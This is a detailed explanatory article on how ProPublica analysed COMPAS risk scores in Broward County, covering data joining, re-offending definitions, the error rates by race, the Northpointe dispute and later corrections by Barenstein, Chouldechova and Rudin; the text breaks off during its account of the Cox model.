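# How ProPublica analysed the COMPAS risk scores, and the Broward County dataset it released

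## The records ProPublica joined and how it defined re-offending

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment that courts, jails and probation departments in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. It is sold by Northpointe (later equivant). On 23 May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a two-part investigation of the tool. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) told the story through defendants, judges and officials. Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu, Lauren Kirchner and Julia Angwin wrote the technical account, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. To find out how accurate the scores were and whether they were biased against certain groups, they had to build a file containing the COMPAS scores of several thousand people and a record of what each person did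 afterwards.

### COMPAS and its scores

Angwin and colleagues report that the scores come from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and criminal records supply the rest. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that the hungry have a right to steal. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe keeps the calculation secret, so ProPublica could study the scores only by comparing them with later events.

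Each score is a decile rank, from 1 to 10, against a comparison group of other offenders. Northpointe explains in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that a person with a 4 looks less risky than 60 percent of the comparison group and more risky than 30 percent. A score of 6 therefore does not mean a 60 percent chance of re-offending. The company drew its national comparison data from more than 30,000 assessments made in 2004 and 2005 at prisons, jails, and parole and probation offices. Each agency picks the comparison group that best fits its population. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one category, higher risk, because Northpointe's guidance describes these as the scores that interest supervision agencies.

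Every pretrial defendant in the data received at least three scores, for the risk of recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. ProPublica analysed only the first two. That choice is open to question, because the guide gives the example of a pretrial agency that uses only the failure-to-appear scales, and Northpointe's *FAQ Document* reports that the general recidivism scale was developed from a sample of people awaiting sentence or entering probation. ProPublica was therefore testing that scale at an earlier stage than the one Northpointe developed it for. But judges in the county received the scores at that earlier stage, so it was a fair test of local practice.

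### Broward County and the people it scored

ProPublica picked COMPAS because it was among the most widely used risk-assessment tools in the country. It picked Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, because it was a large jurisdiction using COMPAS for pretrial release decisions and Florida has a strong open-records law. The sheriff's office had adopted the scores in 2008 as an alternative to building another jail, hoping to identify defendants whom judges could safely release on bail.

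Angwin and colleagues write that nearly everyone arrested in Broward gets a score soon after booking, except people charged with murder and other capital crimes. But in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, an earlier study for the sheriff's office, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) found that the county had enough pretrial staff to cover only the main jail and not its three satellite booking sites. Interviewers missed people who refused to talk, people too impaired or violent to answer, some women bound for the female jail, and people likely to post a small bond and leave. The county recorded 94,253 bookings between January 2009 and late June 2010, but only 9,408 COMPAS assessments in all of 2009. Practice may have changed by 2013, but the county scored about as many people a year in ProPublica's period as it had in 2009. The dataset therefore probably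 describes people who stayed in jail long enough for an interview better than it describes everyone arrested.

### Joining the records

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. It discarded assessments made at parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people with a pretrial score.

ProPublica joined this list to three other sets of records. It downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and used them to identify each person's charges before and after the screening. The sheriff's office supplied jail records from January 2013 to April 2016, and state prison records came from the Florida Department of Corrections website.

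The jail and prison records show how long each person was free to re-offend, which was 623 days on average (standard deviation 329). In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein (2019) reports that ProPublica subtracted time served for the original offence before deciding whether it had observed a non-recidivist for two full years. The undated *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a guide for later users of the data, therefore goes too far when it lists time in custody as a source of bias on the grounds that the two-year clock starts at screening whether or not the person goes home.

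ProPublica joined the criminal records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. It described this as the technique of the 2010 study by Blomberg and colleagues, but they accepted a match if both names agreed, or if the last name and date of birth agreed, provided that the COMPAS assessment fell within 31 days of the booking. Their rule can match records despite a misspelt first name, but it sometimes links the records of different people who share a name. Requiring both names and the date of birth to agree, as ProPublica did, makes that error rarer but misses more true matches.

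A single typing error can corrupt two people's records. If a clerk enters the wrong birth year on a new charge, the charge won't match the person who incurred it, and that person appears not to have re-offended. If the mistyped date belongs to someone else of the same name, the data will wrongly show that person with a criminal history or a new offence.

### The rule for re-offending

ProPublica based its definition of re-offending on Northpointe's validation study, *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009). The study counted as re-offending "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing" for any offence code in the FBI's Uniform Crime Reporting system. ProPublica took this to mean a criminal offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime for which the person was scored.

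To apply that definition, ProPublica first had to work out which crime each score belonged to, and the records did not always make this clear. It looked for a case with an arrest date or charge date within 30 days of the COMPAS assessment. If the dates were further apart, it assumed that it had the wrong offence, according to its working notes, which are reprinted in the documentation of the software toolkit Responsibly. If it could find no case at all, it set the recidivism flag to minus one. ProPublica dropped people who failed the 30-day filter from its logistic regression, a model of how several factors together change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, because it needed case details for that analysis. Its tables of error rates did not require those details and cover a slightly larger group.

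After identifying the original case, ProPublica searched for later charges. It excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations (it did not specify which), arrests for failing to appear in court, and charges filed after the screening for crimes committed before it. Minor offences could still count as re-offending; Angwin and colleagues mention the misdemeanour of driving with an expired licence.

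For violent recidivism, ProPublica used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Blomberg and colleagues, studying the same county, had also counted ordinary assault and battery, all sex offences, and any other charge whose description indicated harm or a threat of injury. ProPublica's narrower definition yields fewer violent recidivists and makes the same violence score look less accurate.

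ProPublica also took the two-year period from Northpointe, quoting the company's practitioners guide, which says the recidivism score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years of the COMPAS administration date." As a second reason, it cited a U.S. Sentencing Commission study of 25,000 federal prisoners, in which most of those who re-offended did so within two years of release.

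An invented example shows how the rules combine. Deputies book a man into the Broward jail for shoplifting on 10 March 2013. The next day, he answers the COMPAS questions and scores 6 for recidivism. He spends no further time in custody until the last entry below.

| Date | Entry in the records | New offence? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 March 2013 | Booking for shoplifting | No | The case behind the score, one day from the screening |
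| June 2013 | Speeding ticket | No | Traffic ticket |
| September 2013 | Arrest for missing a court hearing | No | Failure to appear |
| January 2014 | Charge for a burglary in December 2012 | No | The crime came before the screening |
| October 2014 | Booking for simple battery | Yes | New crime, 19 months after the screening |

The last entry makes him a general recidivist, and because a 6 is a medium score, ProPublica counts it as a correct prediction. He is not a violent recidivist, since simple battery is not on the FBI's list. If the same incident had led to a charge of aggravated assault, he would be both. If it had happened in May 2015, it would have fallen outside the two years. If the clerk's office had entered his birth year wrongly in October 2014, the file would show him with a higher-risk score and no new offence, which is the type of error at the centre of ProPublica's findings.

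### Limits that ProPublica reported

ProPublica knew that wrongly entered names and birth dates had produced bad matches, and it checked a random sample of 400 cases to estimate how many. It found 15 errors, a rate of 3.75 percent, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. If that rate holds for all 11,757 people, roughly 440 were wrongly matched, with a range of about 230 to 650. Errors at this rate could not by themselves produce the large gaps between black and white defendants that ProPublica reported, but they could shift the gaps slightly if they fell more heavily on one group. ProPublica did not break the rate down by race, or separate histories attached to the wrong person from new arrests that were missed.

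ProPublica also reported that it had removed scores with no corresponding charge. Barenstein counts 719 people with such scores, 6.1 percent of the pretrial file.

ProPublica used the sheriff's office's racial categories, which were black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, with 343 people listed as "Other". It is unclear whether these entries reflect what defendants said about themselves or what an officer saw. Hispanic was an alternative to black and white, so the data cannot show how defendants who were both black and Hispanic fared.

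### Limits it left out

The dataset uses arrest as a stand-in for re-offending. Barenstein notes that people may commit new crimes without getting caught, so the amount and aggressiveness of policing may affect the measured rate. This is a serious problem for any comparison between groups. If police caught 40 of every 100 re-offenders in one neighbourhood and 20 of every 100 in another, the first neighbourhood's measured recidivism rate would be twice the second's, even if residents of both behaved identically. In its review of earlier research, ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who suggested that bias in the justice system might distort measured recidivism. They were writing about a rival tool, the Level of Service Inventory, and ProPublica did not extend the warning to its own outcome measure.

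The data also omit charges from outside Broward County. An offence in neighbouring Miami-Dade would not count as recidivism, and someone who left Florida or died would appear not to have re-offended. Criminal histories have the same gap. Angwin and colleagues describe James Rivelli, a Florida man with a score of 3 who had served five years in a Massachusetts prison, and add that COMPAS assessments are supposed to include records from the whole country. If an assessor did include such a record, the score would reflect convictions missing from ProPublica's count of prior offences. This could explain some of the cases in which people have high scores but no apparent criminal past.

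Barenstein, whose main finding is a faulty cut-off date in the two-year sample, lists several smaller defects in an appendix. ProPublica calculated each person's age as of April 2016, when it collected the data, although the age that matters is the one at screening. The resulting error can exceed three years, because the screenings began in January 2013, though Barenstein puts it at up to two. Someone who was 23 at a screening in February 2013 may appear in the file as 26, and so not be counted as young in ProPublica's models, which set the cut-off at 25. Barenstein also found 688 people with more than one screening date. ProPublica kept one date for each and did not explain how it chose. Very few screenings date from June and July 2013. The raw file has the same gap, which suggests that it came from the county's records.

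The largest unexplained gap in the files ProPublica built to study re-offending is the absence of 756 people. The pretrial file numbers people from 1 to 11,757, and everyone numbered 11,002 or above is missing from the re-offending files. Some of them are also among the 719 who had no traceable case, and removing both groups leaves 10,331 people. The ID numbers do not follow the order of screening, so the missing people are not simply the most recently screened. Many had been observed for two years or had re-offended within that time. Barenstein found no reason for the omission, but he left the same people out of his own corrected sample to keep it comparable with ProPublica's.

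## The two-year sample and the error rates by race

For its best-known finding, ProPublica sorted the 7,214 people for whom it believed it had two years of information into four groups, by score (low or higher risk) and by whether they had re-offended within two years. It borrowed the method from a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme. In that study, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a version of the rival tool, wrongly rated 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white men.

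These are the counts for Broward County's black and white defendants:

| | Low score | Higher-risk score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, did not re-offend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, re-offended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not re-offend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, re-offended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-recidivists with a higher-risk score. It was 44.8 percent for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). ProPublica printed the first figure as 44.85, which later writers often round to 44.9. The false negative rate is the share of re-offenders with a low score. It was 28.0 percent for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7 percent for white defendants (461 of 966). So black defendants who did not re-offend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and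 white defendants who re-offended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score.

The positive predictive value is the share of defendants with a higher-risk score who re-offended. Of the 2,174 black defendants with such a score, 1,369 re-offended, which is 63 percent. Of the 854 white defendants with one, 505 did, which is 59 percent. The two groups look similar on this measure. Higher-risk scores were correct slightly more often for black defendants, although their false positive rate was higher.

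### What "61 percent" and "20 percent" measure

ProPublica wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted recidivism 61 percent of the time. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of people with higher-risk scores who re-offended (2,035 of 3,317). It leaves out the 3,897 people with low scores, of whom 2,681 did not re-offend. Counting correct predictions in both groups gives an overall accuracy of 65 percent. That is modest, since predicting that nobody would re-offend would have been right for 55 percent of the sample.

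The claim that the violence score was right only 20 percent of the time has the same basis. Among the 1,986 people whom COMPAS put at higher risk of violence, 389 had a new violent charge. But only 736 of the 6,454 people in this sample, or 11 percent, had such a charge. Even if all 736 had been among the 1,986 people with higher-risk scores, the predictive value would have been only 37 percent. People with higher-risk scores were about two and a half times as likely as people with low scores to have a new violent charge (20 against 8 percent). The score therefore carried some information, but a higher-risk score did not mean that a person was likely to be charged with a new violent offence.

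The violence score shows a racial pattern similar to the general score's. Its false positive rates were 38 percent for black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38 and 63 percent, respectively.

ProPublica also checked whether its results depended on counting medium scores as higher risk. When it counted only scores of 8 to 10, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The ratio between them rose from about two to about three, while the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. By either measure, the disparity is clear at both cutoffs. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reached the same conclusion and added a reason to doubt the stricter cutoff. It produces more false negatives, and earlier research suggests that risk tools are of most interest where a false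 negative is more harmful than a false positive, with estimates ranging from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful.

### Northpointe's objection and ProPublica's reply

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that ProPublica had looked at the wrong errors. Because a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will re-offend, Northpointe argued, the useful number is the share of people with that score who do. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not re-offend. Northpointe also complained, as Barenstein notes, that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar, at 64 percent for black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants. The company called the gap in false positive rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups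 with different distributions of scores.

In its public reply that month, ProPublica accepted that a group with more re-arrests would have more people with higher-risk scores, but argued that the scores looked very different to the defendants. COMPAS rated 59 percent of black defendants as higher risk, while 51 percent re-offended; for white defendants, the figures were 35 percent and 39 percent. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

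This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on Northpointe having made a mistake. A defendant who will not re-offend has good reason to care how often such defendants get a higher-risk score. But ProPublica weakened its case by confusing the two kinds of rate. It wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23 percent of white defendants with comparable scores. Those are the rates among people who did not re-offend. Among people with higher-risk scores, the rate was higher for white defendants, at 41 percent, than for black defendants, at 37 percent.

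ProPublica made a similar slip in a separate technical reply, where it cited likelihood ratios as a test that does not depend on the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the share of defendants who re-offended that had a higher-risk score, divided by the same share among those who did not re-offend. It was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to re-offend than a black defendant with one. But in its own tables, 59 percent of white defendants with higher-risk scores re-offended, compared with 63 percent of black defendants with such scores. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher-risk score raises the odds of re-offending from the group's starting level, which was higher for black defendants.

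The two sides also argued over ROC curves, which plot the share of re-offenders that a score correctly flags against its false positive rate at every cutoff. Northpointe presented similar curves for black and white defendants as evidence against ProPublica. ProPublica objected that Northpointe had smoothed the curves and so hidden differences between them. Even identical curves would be compatible with ProPublica's finding, because at a cutoff of 5 the two groups could be at different points on the same curve.

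In August 2016 Jeff Larson of ProPublica defended the analysis in an exchange on GitHub with a data scientist, abegong (2016). Larson argued that agencies act on thresholds, so it matters who is wrongly scored above them. abegong asked whether ProPublica was claiming that the scores were statistically biased or that they were unfair in some other sense. Larson referred to the published articles, and abegong concluded that ProPublica and Northpointe were "talking past each other".

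### Why both sets of numbers are correct

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement follows from simple arithmetic. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN re-offend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not re-offend gives the false positive rate:

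FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any two-by-two table. ProPublica's counts give:

| Term | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p / (1 − p) | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 |
| FPR (the product) | 0.448 | 0.235 |

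If two groups have the same predictive value and different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. If black and white defendants had both had the whole sample's predictive value (61 percent) and false negative rate (37 percent), the false positive rate would still have been 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. If both groups had instead had the whole sample's false positive and false negative rates, a higher-risk score would have meant a 67 percent chance of re-offending for a black defendant and a 56 percent chance for a white one.

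So ProPublica and Northpointe both reported the tables correctly, apart from ProPublica's slips in its replies. This is now the usual verdict, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states as "Both were right." But the identity shows only that some imbalance is unavoidable when predictive values are equal. It doesn't show that the imbalance is harmless or that equal predictive values are the right goal. It also takes the base rates as given, but these measure recorded re-offending, which depends partly on policing.

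Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and shows how the error rates can lead to unequal treatment. Under a hypothetical rule, a county jails everyone with a higher-risk score for ten days and releases everyone else at once. Among people who would not re-offend, black defendants would spend an average of 4.5 days in jail and white defendants 2.3. Among people who would re-offend, the averages would be 7.2 and 5.2 days. Northpointe's measure would not reveal this difference. The difference does not come only from defendants with long records. In the paper's first version, Chouldechova (2016) found that, among people charged with misdemeanours, the gap in false positive rates persisted for those with similar numbers of prior offences.

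### The faulty cutoff date

Both sides were using a flawed sample. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica said that it had removed people with less than two years of information, but its code did something else. Berkeley D-Lab's *Chapter 4 Bias in the algorithm* reproduces the line that selects the sample. It keeps a person who meets either of two conditions:

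- the person re-offended within 730 days
- ProPublica observed the person for more than 730 days

Someone screened after 1 April 2014 cannot meet the 730-day observation condition, and so enters the sample only by re-offending.

If 100 people were screened in October 2014 and police re-arrested 30 of them before the records ended, the rule would keep those 30 and drop the other 70. The sample would then show a recidivism rate of 100 percent for a group whose observed rate was 30 percent. The rule is flawed because it selects people screened this late by whether they re-offended, which is the outcome ProPublica wanted to measure. It may have seemed reasonable because it labels each person correctly, since someone who has re-offended after five months has also re-offended within two years.

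Barenstein found the error in 2019 by plotting the number of people in the sample by screening date. The recidivism rate was between 35 and 38 percent for people screened in each quarter up to March 2014, 99 percent for those screened in the next quarter, and 100 percent after that. Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica had misunderstood the problem or made a coding mistake.

The rule wrongly included 998 people, all of them re-offenders. Barenstein corrected this by dropping everyone screened after 1 April 2014, which cuts the sample from 7,214 to 6,216 and the number of two-year re-offenders from 3,251 to 2,253. The two-year re-offending rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. As a check, Barenstein applied a survival method, which can handle different lengths of follow-up, to the fuller file of 10,331 people and estimated that 34 percent had re-offended within two years.

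Even with the 1 April cutoff, some people screened early in 2014 spent time in custody for the original offence, so ProPublica did not observe them for two years outside custody and dropped them if they had not re-offended. Moving the cutoff back to 15 January 2014 avoids most of this problem and barely changes the base rate, which is 36.3 percent.

### What the correction changes

For the whole sample, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with higher-risk scores who re-offended, falls from 61 to 52 percent. Low scores look better, because the share of people with them who re-offended falls from 31 to 24 percent. Overall accuracy barely changes, from 65.4 to 65.8 percent, but it is less impressive than before because predicting that nobody would re-offend would now be right 64 percent of the time.

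The 998 extra people do not affect the false positive rate, because they all re-offended and the rate is calculated only from people who did not. They barely affect the false negative rate, which is calculated from re-offenders, because they happened to have similar scores to the other re-offenders. Of the 998, 37.6 percent had low scores, compared with 37.3 percent of the re-offenders who belonged in the sample.

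The same pattern holds within each race. The percentages below follow from Barenstein's counts:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
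| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and so does Chouldechova's explanation, since the base rates are still about 12 points apart. But the corrected sample doesn't support ProPublica's argument against Northpointe that COMPAS underestimated how many white defendants would re-offend, and that the most likely error for a white defendant was a mistaken low score. In that sample, 32 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk score and 30 percent re-offended, with 349 false positives and 314 false negatives. ProPublica had also pointed out that more black defendants were scored as higher risk than re-offended, and that gap is larger in the corrected sample, at 57 percent against 43 percent. These comparisons depend heavily on the cutoff. If only scores of 8 to 10 counted as higher risk, COMPAS would have flagged 19 percent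 of the original sample, far fewer than re-offended.

Northpointe's claim of equal predictive values also looks a little weaker. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found a statistically significant difference in ProPublica's uncorrected file, with a lower predictive value for white defendants. In the corrected counts, the gap grows from about 4 percentage points to 6. The gap may arise because black defendants in the higher-risk category were more likely to have scores of 8, 9 or 10, since their scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10 while white defendants' were concentrated at the low end. The same score could therefore still imply the same risk for both groups.

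Northpointe had reanalysed ProPublica's files for its critique without noticing the mistake, even though it distorts the predictive values much more than the error rates. The company had relied on the predictive values and dismissed the error rates. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who defended COMPAS in a 2016 rejoinder to ProPublica, also missed the mistake.

ProPublica used the same selection rule for violent recidivism, so the 11 percent base rate and 20 percent predictive value for the violence score are probably too high as well. Barenstein did not calculate corrected figures for them.

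## What the logistic regression and survival models show

The error rates compare all black defendants with all white defendants, although the two groups differed in age and criminal record. To check whether those differences explained the gap, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which compares the scores of defendants with similar recorded characteristics. It then fitted a Cox model, a survival model that compares how quickly groups re-offend, to test how well the scores predicted re-offending.

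### The logistic model and "45 percent more likely"

The logistic model predicts whether a defendant received a low or higher-risk score. ProPublica fitted the model to the 6,172 people in the two-year sample with usable case details, including 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the odds of a higher-risk score.

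| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 (against 25 to 45) | 1.308 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 (against 25 to 45) | −1.356 | 0.26 |
| Re-offended within two years | 0.686 | 1.99 |
| Black (against white) | 0.477 | 1.61 |
| Hispanic (against white) | −0.428 | 0.65 |
| Female | 0.221 | 1.25 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Misdemeanour charge (against felony) | −0.311 | 0.73 |

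Being black raised the odds of a higher-risk score by slightly less than two extra prior offences did. Re-offending is an unusual predictor because it happened after the screening and cannot have influenced the score. ProPublica included it to compare defendants with the same outcome. If black defendants had higher scores only because more of them went on to re-offend, the racial gap in scores should disappear in this comparison, but it remained.

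ProPublica summarised the race coefficient by writing that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. An odds ratio of 1.61 does not mean 61 percent more likely, because odds and probabilities are different scales. To convert one to the other, take the model's constant, −1.526, which gives a baseline probability p₀ of 0.179. Then:

Ratio of probabilities = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) = 1.61 / (0.821 + 0.179 × 1.61) = 1.45

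The baseline belongs to one kind of person, a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no re-offence. The 45 percent figure compares him with a black man who matches him on everything else. For other people the same coefficient gives other ratios, calculated here from the published coefficients:

| Man | Chance of higher-risk score if white | If black | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
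| Aged 25 to 45, felony, no priors, no re-offence | 18% | 26% | 1.45 |
| The same, with five priors | 45% | 57% | 1.26 |
| Under 25, felony, five priors, re-offended | 86% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Over 45, misdemeanour, no priors, no re-offence | 4% | 6% | 1.57 |

The ratio falls as the baseline rises, since no probability can exceed 100 percent. But the gap in percentage points is wider for the man with five priors (12 points) than for the man with none (8 points). ProPublica's 45 percent was therefore calculated correctly for the reference person, but is not an average for black defendants.

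ProPublica fitted the same kind of model to the violence score, using data on 4,020 people and violent re-offending as a predictor. The race coefficient is 0.659. The reference man's chance of a higher-risk score is 10 percent if he is white and 17 percent if he is black, which ProPublica reported as 77 percent more likely. Age matters far more than race. If the white reference man were under 25, his chance would be 71 percent, or 7.4 times as high, which ProPublica described as "6.4 times more likely".

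### The dispute over the reversed model

Northpointe called these models "reverse" regressions and said they were misspecified and that ProPublica had miscalculated the ratios. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, thought ProPublica had confused its independent and dependent variables, because a score comes before re-offending and should predict it. ProPublica replied that it had been testing whether race was related to getting a high score once other factors were held constant, not trying to predict who would re-offend.

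That answers the charge of confusion. A more serious problem is that re-offending within two years depends partly on chance, so two people with the same outcome may have had different risks. For example, a hypothetical score that is right about everyone's risk could rate people high if their true risk is 60 percent and low if it is 20 percent. In this example, half of group A and a quarter of group B have the higher risk.

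| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with a high score | 50% | 25% |
| Share with a high score among re-offenders | 75% | 50% |
| Share with a high score among non-re-offenders | 33% | 14% |

A logistic regression that controlled for re-offending would show that members of group A had three times the odds of a high score, even though people with the same risk get the same score regardless of group.

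ProPublica's model is less exposed to this problem than the example, because it also holds age band, prior offences and type of charge constant. The race coefficient can still reflect any real difference in risk that those predictors miss. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so the coefficient must come from other inputs, such as exact age, drug use or employment. ProPublica went too far when it told Northpointe that the regression had accounted for the difference in recidivism rates.

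### Predicting re-offending from the score

Flores and colleagues used ProPublica's file to run the regression in the other direction, predicting re-offending from the COMPAS score among the 5,278 black and white defendants in the logistic sample. They took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is biased if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups.

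With only age and sex held constant, black defendants' odds of re-offending were 1.45 times white defendants' odds (the resemblance to ProPublica's 45 percent is a coincidence). Adding the decile score to the model lowered the ratio to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant. Each extra point on the score multiplied the odds by 1.30. An interaction term, which tests whether a point raised the odds more for one race than for the other, was 0.99, or practically no difference. The re-offending rates in each band were also close: 29 percent of white and 35 percent of black defendants with low scores, 53 and 56 percent with medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent with high scores.

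These results contradict ProPublica's claim, in its reply to Northpointe, that after correcting for other factors "black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants." Flores and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction. Their sample also inherited the faulty cutoff date, which raised the number of white re-offenders by about half and the number of black re-offenders by about 41 percent. A corrected sample would therefore probably give a ratio somewhat above 1.09.

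Flores and colleagues' evidence that the violence score is unbiased is weaker than they suggest. Among defendants with the same score, black defendants had 1.24 times the odds of a violent re-arrest that white defendants had, a difference they describe as insignificant. But adding race to their model raises its chi-square statistic from 345.34 to 350.49, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so the difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. That would be a form of bias under the standard Flores and colleagues adopted, though one in which the score understated black defendants' recorded risk relative to white defendants'.

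The two regressions repeat the earlier dispute, and neither result refutes the other. ProPublica held the outcome constant and compared scores, as the false positive and false negative rates do, while Flores and colleagues held the score constant and compared outcomes, as the predictive values do.

### Does age explain the gap?

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accepted ProPublica's question but disputed its answer. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, they argued that ProPublica had modelled age badly and so mistook an effect of age for an effect of race.

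Their evidence comes from the raw scores, which COMPAS calculates before converting them to deciles. Northpointe's documentation describes a linear formula, in which each extra year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount. Someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. Plotted against age, these lowest scores form a curve rather than the straight line a linear formula would produce. The lowest general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The lowest violence score falls much faster among the young, by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22.

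In the preprint of the same paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrongly wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica had entered age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), as the preprint's own table of coefficients shows. In the published version, they drop that claim and argue that three broad bands approximate the curve poorly, particularly at younger ages.

The corrected objection has merit. The median age at screening was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. ProPublica's model treats these ages as equal because both fall in the middle band, but on the curve those six years correspond to a difference of about a third of a point in the raw score. The race coefficient would include some of that difference.

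Rudin and colleagues rebuilt the data from the raw records, measured age at screening, and avoided the faulty cutoff by keeping only people with two years of follow-up. Their race coefficient, from 5,759 observations, was 0.521, slightly larger than ProPublica's, so ProPublica's result does not depend on its data errors. But they kept the three age bands, so it is unclear how much of the coefficient a finer measure of age would remove.

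Rudin and colleagues mainly tested whether race helps to predict what is left of the raw score after subtracting the age curve. In a linear model that also included criminal history, adding race only reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562, and three machine-learning methods showed similarly small gains. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But a meaningful gap between groups can produce only a small gain in accuracy. By a rough calculation, a difference of 0.2 points between black and other defendants would be enough to produce the improvement in the linear model. For a young adult, that is about the same as the effect of a four-year age difference. The test therefore makes a large independent link with race unlikely, but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

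Rudin and colleagues also found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score once they had removed the effect of age. They had no answers to the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, one of which asks how hard the person finds it to get a job paying above the minimum wage. If such answers drive much of the score, black defendants could score higher because of poverty or unemployment. The researchers raise this possibility and argue that only publishing the formula could settle it.

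Rudin and colleagues also question the error rates. A rule that predicts re-arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, and a false negative rate about 10 points higher for white defendants. They reason that ProPublica must have considered age and criminal history acceptable grounds for a score, since it controlled for them. That doesn't follow, because a researcher can control for a factor just to learn how much of a gap it explains. The age rule's gap in false positive rates is also only about half of COMPAS's 21-point gap, although Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple model using age and prior offences had gaps as large as COMPAS's.

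Rudin and colleagues also list people with long criminal records and low scores, including a man with 22 earlier arrests and a violence score of 1. They suspect that staff entered wrong or incomplete information into COMPAS. ProPublica's data contains matching errors, so some of these records may instead belong to other people.

### The Cox model

The logistic model requires knowing whether each person re-offended within two years. A Cox model uses the time to re-offence, so it can include people whom ProPublica observed for less than two years. ProPublica fitted its Cox model to data on 10,314 people, of whom 5,147 were black and 3,569 white.

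Each person is at risk from the day of screening until a new offence or 1 April 2016, whichever comes first. Days in custody do not count. A man who is in jail from day 100 to day 160 and commits a new offence on day 300 contributes one interval from day 0 to day 100, which ends without an offence, and another from day 160 to day 300, which ends with one. This is why the 10,314 people produce 13,344 intervals. The code drops 32 rows whose dates are in the wrong order because of errors in the jail records, according to Berkeley D-Lab, which reran it.

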